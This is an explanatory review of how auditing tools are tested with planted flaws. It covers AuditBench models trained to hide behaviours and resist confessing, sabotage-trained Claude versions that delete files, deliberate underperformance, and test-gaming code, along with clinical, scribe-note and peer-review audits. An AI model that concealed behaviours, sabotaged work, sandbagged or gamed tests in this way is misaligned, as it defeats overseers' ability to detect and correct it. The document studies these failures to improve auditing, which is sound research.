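A test on a single model can't show whether a tool works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of training against confession. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

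Half the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated it and 3,000 were ordinary. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictional model. These models then took on the fictional model's identity. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger form of training against confession cut both rates to 2% or less.

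The auditor is an investigator agent, a language model given tools and told to look for problems in another model, the target. It can chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in all but one it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits up to ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. A second language model compares the guesses with the true description and records a success if any of them captures the behaviour. The team ran each set-up 16 times on every model, which makes 896 runs per set-up.

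| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many openings of documents, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message in many invented conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues many answers whose first words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
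| Petri transcripts | The agent reads the 50 most worrying conversations that Petri held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty as it answers | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes the prompts in bulk. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. The gain therefore came from sending the target a large variety of prompts, which the agent rarely did on its own.

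Results varied widely between behaviours. Ordinary chat was enough to expose flattery, which shows up in most answers. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that care unusually strongly about animal welfare, the transcripts reduced the agent's successes from 60 runs in 64 to 37. Few of the 14 behaviours resemble sabotage, the main target of Petri's standard instructions, so the 30.9% is a poor guide to how well Petri finds what its designers built it to find.

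AuditBench's own models contained a flaw that nobody had planted. Some of the training data for the stronger anti-confession method had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, and the resulting models sometimes finished an answer and then made up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models trained by that method. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. The success rate for ordinary chat is now 35.5%, against about 37% in March. Researchers can plant a flaw without knowing what other flaws the model has, so an agent that correctly reported the invented replies would have scored nothing for it.

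### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether a tool's output pointed clearly to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not make the agent more successful, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the target's responses, it often started them with words the target would probably have produced anyway.

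Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used the questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering was worse because it made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agents then spent their time investigating.

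Even relevant evidence can be hard to interpret. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed active features about the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries plainly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see why such evidence matters, but the agent has to think of the right explanation among thousands.

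The sparse autoencoder did sometimes help. One of the models sceptical of AI regulation was identified in only 1 of 16 runs when the agent used chat, but in 8 of 16 when it used the autoencoder's features and 15 of 16 when it used scaffolded text completion.

An AuditBench score measures the combined performance of a tool and the agent using it. In the published tests, that agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to help less as agents improve, and the tools might rank differently with a better investigator. Anyone relying on the published ranking should rerun the tests with the agent or people who will do the real audits.

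### Ten guesses at a flaw that must exist

AuditBench counts an audit as a success if one of ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. An auditor who gave a regulator ten allegations, only one of them correct, would leave much of the work undone. Each model has only one planted behaviour, so at most one of ten distinct guesses can match it. Some of the other nine may be true, because the team did not remove the original Llama model's quirks, but the scoring does not check them.

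With ten guesses, the agent could also succeed by luck. It never sees the list of 14 behaviours, but anyone who follows AI safety could guess that a model might flatter users, agree with their mistakes or promote itself. If the same ten guesses, written without speaking to any model, covered three of the 14 behaviours, they would succeed on 21% of the models. Submitting one fixed list for all 56 models would be an easy way to measure this. The instructions make lucky guesses less likely, since the agent has to name a specific behaviour and what triggers it, and the grader should reject vague descriptions. A stricter score could count only the agent's first choice.

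The instructions also tell the agent that the researchers have planted a behaviour, and that it should keep searching even when it is certain it has found the answer. A real auditor has to decide whether there is a problem and when to stop looking. AuditBench's success rate is therefore a lenient measure of sensitivity, and the benchmark has no measure of specificity because the agent never has to clear a sound model.

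A smaller experiment did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. One of the researchers, who normally reviews the results of real audits, then had two hours to review these.

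The researcher classified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one and each benign model less than 50% likely. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, and the team had not trained them to.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It usually scored individual incriminating conversations correctly, but its overall summary and average scores did not reveal them because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the incriminating conversations by reading those with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version of Sonnet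 4.5. The success of an audit can therefore depend on which benign models are used for comparison.

Auditors did much worse when the flaw was harder to see. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

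Model diffing is a way to find what changed during fine-tuning, the further training that gives a finished model new behaviours. Kocher and colleagues run the fine-tuned model and its earlier version on the same ordinary web pages. At each point in the text, both versions score every possible next token, and the researchers list the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most after fine-tuning. They then find which tokens appear on the most lists.

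The method produced words related to at least a third of the 52 planted errors in the open replication of the 2025 game. They included "chocolate", the names of several chemical elements (one planted error concerns atomic numbers) and "Kotlin", a programming language. That is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model about itself. But the researchers matched the words against a list of the planted errors, and an auditor without the list would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant. In their tests on other models, an agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning better when it had the words.

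Two further methods have been tested on AuditBench. The first, in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), isolates the strongest direction in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It substantially outperformed earlier tools on models trained on documents but scored close to the baseline on those trained on conversations. The second exaggerates the differences between two models' word choices. It performed as well as the first and still worked without the earlier version of the model, which outside auditors may not have.

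Shenoy and colleagues report that their introspection add-on raised the agent's success on AuditBench to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In the latest results from Sheshadri and colleagues, the best scaffolded tool reaches 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the add-on still leads, or by how much.

A comparison can also report real differences and still miss the planted behaviour. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to secretly assume its user is a woman with the version from before that training. Both of their methods missed the assumption, which rarely affected answers to the 1,000 prompts they used. The methods reported real differences, but these were side effects of the training. One was that the earlier model explained complex ideas in a more structured way.

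### Whether planted flaws represent natural ones

AuditBench gives strong reason to doubt that results from planted flaws carry over to natural ones, which a model picks up without anyone intending it. The results don't carry over reliably even from one kind of planted flaw to another. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

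The best tool, scaffolded text completion, did much better on the easier models. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. If only one natural flaw in ten resembled those planted with documents, its expected success rate would be about 37%. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

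One explanation is that training on a narrow subject leaves obvious marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted facts or habits. They recorded each model's internal activity on the first five tokens of random web pages, subtracted the activity of the version from before this training, and averaged the result over 10,000 pages. The average difference revealed the planted subject, although the pages had nothing to do with it. Adding the difference to the activity of a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about cakes when asked for a joke. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

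Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed these marks, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour as well. Their test could detect only the kind of mark it was designed to find. Kocher and colleagues mixed up to two parts of unrelated text with one part of planted material, and their method still identified the subject better than Minder's did. A test model that seems realistic when examined with one tool may therefore still be unrealistically easy to examine with another.

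Clumsy training can also make a flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published sets of test models and found that many had lost some general ability. In one set of 19 models, a tool that reads words from a model's intermediate calculations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damaged models may therefore make such a tool look worse than it would on a commercial model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model shows the planted behaviour only when it should, keeps its knowledge and conversational skill, and otherwise behaves like the original.

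The planted behaviour may also be too faint for a fair test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench and found that only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough to use. An auditor who misses a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows may not have made much of a mistake.

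Software engineers have studied the same question with far more data, because programmers keep records of the real bugs they fix. No comparable collection of confirmed natural flaws exists for language models. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche found that tests detected automatically generated faults, called mutants, about as often as real faults, while faults planted by hand were harder to detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five programs and found that tests which caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, but 17% of the real faults had no mutant that was a suitable stand-in. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) found that the relationship became weak once they controlled for the number of tests, although the test suites with the highest mutation scores still found more real faults.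 Artificial bugs are thus a rough guide to which tests are better, and a less reliable guide to how many real bugs the tests will catch.

Medical tests can look more accurate than they are when they are studied on obvious cases. Early studies of carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein, found high levels in nearly all patients with advanced bowel cancer and in few healthy people. Later studies found normal levels in many patients with early cancers and raised levels in people with other diseases. Ransohoff and Feinstein used this example in 1978 to argue that a test's accuracy depends on the range of patients in the study. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) reviewed many published studies and found that those comparing known patients with a separate healthy group reported a diagnostic odds ratio three times as high as studies of the patients a clinic would normally see. The ratio is the odds of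 a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the well. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 81, while a test with a ratio of 27 would have about 84% for each.

Several of AuditBench's behaviours resemble advanced disease, since they appear in most answers and can be described in one line. A natural flaw may show up only in long tasks, or as a slight tendency across many situations. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Months earlier, an audit of the same general kind had caught all three planted saboteurs. The models and behaviours were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the medical example would lead one to expect this sort of failure.

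There is a little direct evidence on natural flaws, and some of it is encouraging. Kane, Jiao and colleagues fine-tune a small, random share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. They tried this on Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Another team's large search for revealing prompts had found that behaviour but no sign that the model would insult users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims, and none for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the earlier search, though a search that finds nothing can't prove that a behaviour is absent. The method also requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour in advance, and Kane, Jiao and colleagues have not compared it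 with other methods in a realistic audit.

Researchers who plant flaws can reply that natural flaws make a biased test set too, because the only ones available are those somebody has already found, which are probably easier to find than the rest. Planting also lets a team keep the behaviour the same while changing how the model learned it, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues found how much the training method matters. They recommend testing every tool on many kinds of planted model, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

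The reply is strongest when a tool fails. If a tool can't find a behaviour that a healthy test model shows often, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one. A success is weaker evidence, especially on models trained on documents, and it would be unwise to quote 58% as the chance of catching a real problem. Companies could improve the evidence by keeping copies of models whose natural flaws were discovered only after release, and giving them to auditors who have not heard about the incidents.

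## Planted errors in prediction models and documents, with false alarms counted

AuditBench contains no sound models, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, included complete notes as well as flawed ones when they tested ways of using a language model to find omissions in the notes of medical consultations. One method flagged 99.0% of the notes with an omission, the highest rate in the study, but it also flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, so a flag was almost no evidence of an omission. If the team had tested only flawed notes, this method would have looked like the best.

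Adding sound cases to a test is harder than it looks, because researchers have to be sure that the cases really are sound.

### A blinded audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from a large stroke trial that recorded 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. They trained four kinds of model, ranging from a regression to a neural network, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. That gave them eight sound models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed. There were three kinds of flaw:

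- **Under-predicted subgroup:** the model gave too low a risk to patients with a certain combination of characteristics, such as women with loss of half their visual field. The planted error was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into about 27%.
- **Reversed direction:** a well-established risk factor, such as age, lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **Implausible step:** the risk jumped or dropped by 1.0 in log-odds at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

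GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each prediction model three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but it had no access to the model's internal workings. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem and allowed it to report none, but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws.

Liu and Yang committed the answer key and the judging rules to a private repository before the first run, and a program applied the rules. A step counted as found only if the auditor named the right variable and direction and placed the step close to the planted one. While reviewing the set-up, they noticed that error messages from the auditor's tool exposed the code that added the flaws, and they fixed the leak before any audit began.

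The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better described as 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The auditor missed the smallest of the reversals. When it found a flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first among the problems.

But the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models. Its lists were longer for sound models, averaging 17.3 problems compared with 10.0 for flawed ones. Checking whether the auditor reported any problem, or counting the problems, would not have helped a reader identify the models with planted flaws.

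The order of the list was more informative. Suppose a user raises an alarm only if the first problem on the list passes Liu and Yang's check against the model. The user would have caught the planted flaw in at least 68 of the 72 runs on models with one, and raised an alarm in 6 of the 24 runs on models without one. Some of those six alarms may be correct, since a model trained on real patients can have faults that nobody planted.

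### Wrong reports and trivial ones

The auditor reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the rule fixed in advance, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. The rule was based on the model's average behaviour. To pass, a step or a subgroup error had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, which is enough to move a risk of 50% to about 56%.

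After seeing the results, Liu and Yang examined the failures again. In 412 cases the model had the feature the auditor described, but it was smaller than 0.25. Nearly all of these were small steps in the two kinds of model that build predictions from steps. In another 79 cases the model behaved as described for at least 5% of patients, though not on average. They could not find the problems described in the remaining 164 reports, which are 15% of the checkable reports.

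The 60% is therefore the share of reports that did not meet a standard of importance, while the 15% is the share that described something apparently not there. A hospital would have good reason to care about the 60%, because its staff would have to sort through many trivial steps to find a serious fault. The 15% matters more to someone who suspects that the auditor invents problems. It is also the less reliable figure, because Liu and Yang chose its thresholds after seeing the reports and set no minimum size for a real effect. A false-alarm rate usually means the share of sound cases that are wrongly flagged, whereas both of these figures are shares of reports.

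Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to carry out the same audit. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The program had an advantage in this comparison because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it report only effects large enough to pass. Writing it still took some work, as an early version found none of the planted subgroups in a trial on simulated data.

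The program's success shows that these flaws were easy to find for anyone who knew what kinds to look for, and the language model's instructions supplied most of that information. The 96% is good evidence that a language model can search for known kinds of flaw without a purpose-written procedure. It does not show that the model would detect kinds nobody had described, and detecting those is the main reason to want a general auditor.

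An auditor can also describe a model accurately but report relationships that don't hold in new patients. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions. It also identified 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. The rest were mostly noise that the models had learned and the auditor had described accurately.

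### Why judges miss omissions

A prediction model returns an answer whenever the auditor queries it, but a document may omit information. Fox and colleagues studied this problem in notes written by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. Earlier human audits had found that omissions were the most common error in such notes. The usual automatic check is a language-model judge, which reads the transcript and the note and reports problems.

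To test these judges, the team needed complete notes as well as flawed ones. Notes written by clinicians were unsuitable. A language-model audit found that all 98 examined differed from the transcript in at least one important way. The team therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and planted one error in each copy. Deleting a fact was difficult because the notes repeated information, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a later check. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with a false or altered statement, and 112 corrected notes.

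Eight versions of the judge scored flawed notes and their corrected copies separately. When the flaw was a false statement, they gave the flawed note the worse score 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

The team's explanation is that a false statement gives the judge text to compare with the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing to compare. To find an omission, the judge must first work out everything that should be there. Telling the judge to check for completeness did not solve this. In one version, it raised the share of omissions flagged from 9.6% to 42.3% but also raised false alarms from 7.4% to 32.1%, much as lowering the threshold for flagging would. Combining eight verdicts and having software rewrite the instructions didn't produce a usable detector either.

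Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways, one with a series of separate steps and the other with a single long prompt and more room for the model to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness (eight votes) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
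| Score for accuracy and completeness (eight scores) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, with a flag if any critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Check of about 62 unfiltered facts, with a flag for any gap | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The method in the last row, which flagged almost everything, also listed facts and checked them. No real note contains all 62 facts, so the final rule made the verdict useless even though the evidence was good. Averaging the results can instead miss flawed notes. In a smaller held-out set, one missing fact among about 38 barely changed a note's average. With the same underlying checks and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

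Even the best method missed most of the omissions. When the note repeated the deleted fact under another heading, the separate-steps method never flagged the deletion in 57 attempts. That method was also worse than ordinary judges at recognising false statements, so a user would need both the method and the judges.

The thresholds failed when Fox and colleagues tried the methods on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, where a panel had already identified the omissions. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission, but also 44.2% of those that the panel had cleared. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because the panel could have missed omissions. After the team reset the threshold, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The team works for a company that sells evaluation tools and designed the method it recommends,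 though it has published the test notes and prompts.

### Agreeing on which omissions matter

A rule that flags missing critical facts requires someone to decide which facts are critical. At first, two language models agreed on this only slightly more often than expected by chance. They graded 171 possible errors as critical, supporting or peripheral, and gave the same grade 66% of the time, compared with about 59% expected by chance given how often each model used each grade. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18.

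Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with examples and a sequence of tests. An error is critical if it might change what the next doctor does, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. An error that only weakens the record is supporting, and any other error is peripheral. With this rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items.

The rubric probably explains much of the improvement, but it may not explain all of it. The first pair were successive models from one family, while the second pair came from different companies and graded a different set of items. In a design closer to the original comparison, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric also made the models grade more severely. On 472 items, the share that one model family graded as critical rose from 51% to 64%.

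Two models that follow the same rule can agree on a grade that a doctor would reject, so the team also asked an independent clinician to apply the rubric without seeing the existing grades. The clinician gave the same grade for 9 of 12 items and was one grade away on the other three. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Missing commitments in safety documents

The low scores that safety frameworks received in Stelling and colleagues' study mostly reflect missing or incomplete commitments, the kind of defect these judges found hardest to detect. A language model asked whether a framework is sound might notice that two paragraphs contradict each other but miss that the framework has no rule for stopping development.

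A rubric helps because it turns the open question into a list of specific things to check. But the clinical study suggests that the way a rubric usually combines the answers is a weakness. If 65 criteria had equal weights, losing one commitment completely would lower the total by only 1.5 points, even if it were the commitment to stop. A regulator could avoid this by making a few criteria mandatory, so that a high average could not offset failing one of them.

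The conversation between doctor and patient determines what the note should contain, but a framework also has no equivalent of that transcript. A framework rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so a risk that neither they nor the company considered would be missing from both the rubric and the framework. If a company deletes a binding promise from the main text but leaves a mention of it in the introduction, a judge may also conclude that the promise is still there.

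### Human reviewers and inserted errors

Medical journals have tested human reviewers in a similar way. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to this number. Some reviewers didn't know they were in a study, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low average.

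A later BMJ trial used more papers and tried to train the reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them in turn to 607 reviewers. On average, reviewers found roughly 30% of the major errors each time: 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training helped at first, but ASAPbio notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. According to a Cochrane review of ten studies, reviewer training may slightly improve error detection.

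The BMJ reviewers found biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The reviewers who would have let a paper through thus found fewer of its faults. Neither trial gave reviewers an unaltered paper, so the results cannot show how many sound papers the stricter reviewers would have rejected.

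A paper's conclusion can also affect how hard reviewers look for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of the same paper, which differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They rated the methods higher in the version where the treatment worked, although the methods were identical. A reviewer who likes the conclusion of a safety report may be lenient in the same way.

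*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) tested how well reviewers detected naturally occurring omissions in about 120 reports of clinical trials. Two experienced reviewers provided the reference answers. Inexperienced reviewers using an online checklist identified 83.6% of the inadequately reported items, while the journals' usual peer review identified 19.0%.

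Checklist users also raised more false alarms, criticising 37.1% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20.1% under the usual process. But the usual process criticised inadequate items at almost the same rate, so on this task its criticisms did not distinguish the two. The checklist users distinguished them fairly well despite their inexperience. This supports the lesson from the clinical notes, though the reference answers here are two experts' judgements, not planted facts.

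People may not share language models' particular difficulty in catching omissions. In a study by Biro and colleagues, 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained a false statement or a harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors mishandled the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. However, the doctors did poorly on both, and four errors are too few for a firm comparison.

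### Language models as reviewers of papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task as the BMJ's reviewers. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, they planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency. The team tested twelve reviewing systems, one of them only on astrophysics. Each system also read unaltered copies of the papers it reviewed.

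The best system in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81%. Results depended heavily on the choice of model. With the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 61% of the astrophysics errors. Two small models trained specifically on reviews of papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

The results for citation errors show the value of making a system carry out a check. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to fetch and read the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. One of the others, a general-purpose agent, had much the same instructions and access to the papers but never fetched any. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the literature.

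Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, but these are shares of flags, not of papers. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and may have flagged every paper. The judges considered only 2.8% of these flags clearly false. Unaltered papers can still contain errors, so the team had to judge each flag separately, and it used language models for most of that work.

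The share of flags that are false can also rise when a system improves by raising fewer false flags. Longer instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but they also cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

Without a measure of false alarms, it's hard to tell whether a reviewer catches more errors because it is more perceptive or because it comments more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. But the best system made 512 comments and the worst made 125, so the best caught about one planted error for every seven comments and the worst about one for every four. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all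 missed were deletions.

Results from different tests are not comparable, because researchers choose how difficult the errors are. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and deleting text made it harder. The benchmark in *FLAWS* (2025) excludes any error that a language model would be likely to find more than about 20% of the time. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one reasoning error each, and the best system found 27% of the errors. Some of the errors counted as missed were in its working notes but not in its final review, so scoring only the final review doesn't show whether a reviewer overlooked an error or decided not to report it.

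### Fallacies in engineering safety arguments

Engineering safety arguments are the documents that most resemble a safety framework, but experiments that plant fallacies in them are much harder to find. A safety argument explains why a system, such as a reactor or an air traffic control service, is safe enough to operate, and it links each claim to evidence. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006) surveyed real safety arguments and used the faulty reasoning they found to help build a taxonomy of fallacies. Such faults therefore occur in practice, but nobody can tell how many the survey missed, because there was no complete list of faults to check it against.

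Graydon and Holloway (2017) came closer to a test with known answers. They examined published methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and showed that the methods could give implausible results. Proposals for these methods had usually relied on a worked example that gave a sensible answer, but an instrument that always gave the same answer could pass such a test.

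## Agreement between raters of AI safety practice

Nobody has planted flaws in a whole company, so teams that rate AI companies have no known correct scores to test theirs against. As a weaker check, some teams have two people score the same company separately and report how often the scores match. If the scores often differ, a company's rating depends on who scored it, but even scores that nearly always match may be wrong, because two people can make the same mistake.

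### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement:

Percentage agreement = items scored alike ÷ all items scored

This is useful for finding the items that cause trouble, but it makes no allowance for luck. Two scorers who tossed coins would agree on about half of a list of yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

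Kappa is 1 when the scorers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer gives each answer. For pass-or-fail items, it is the product of the two scorers' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates.

Suppose two people check a company against 100 requirements and both think that it meets nearly all of them:

| | Second scorer passes | Second scorer fails |
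|---|---|---|
| **First scorer passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **First scorer fails** | 5 | 5 |

Two scorers agree on 90 of 100 requirements. Each scorer passes 90 of the 100, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Most of their agreement comes from easy passes. At least one scorer found a failure in 15 requirements, but both found one in only five of those. If the scorers had instead agreed on 45 passes and 45 failures, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

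Some statisticians consider it a fault that kappa can be low for two careful scorers merely because the company they are scoring is good. Auditors have more reason to accept the low figure, because an audit is meant to find failures. If a team publishes the percentage agreement, the kappa and each scorer's pass rate, readers can judge for themselves.

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between A and B as heavily as one between A and F. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits two scorers using ordered grades:

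Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In a weighted kappa, a two-grade gap between raters counts twice as much as a one-grade gap if the weights are linear, and four times as much if they are quadratic. The choice can change the result considerably, so the figure means little unless the team states which weights it used.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and for yes-or-no answers, ordered grades or numbers. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, so it suits a panel whose members each grade only some of the cases.

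The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases rather than differences between raters or random error. One version counts it as disagreement when a rater is always ten points stricter than the others, which matters if there is a pass mark. Another version ignores constant strictness, which is enough if the scores are only for ranking. The correlation also depends on whether it is calculated for one rater or for the average of a panel. If it is 0.40 for a single rater, it is about 0.73 for the average of four raters with independent errors.

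In 1977, Landis and Koch suggested calling kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, but many papers still use the labels.

### Two scorers and yes-or-no questions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) measured how much ten developers of large general-purpose AI models disclose about their work. It used 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer, such as whether it states the size of its main model. Two researchers answered each question independently and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.67. Most disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked information or the two had interpreted the question slightly differently.

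Many of those answers were probably easy to score, since two people who both find nothing will usually agree. In the final results, no developer earned a point on 18 of the questions, and three developers earned none of the 32 points for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models. These cases make up 258 of the 1,000 answers. If the scorers agreed on all 258, their 148 disagreements fell among the other 742 answers, where agreement would be 80% and kappa about 0.60.

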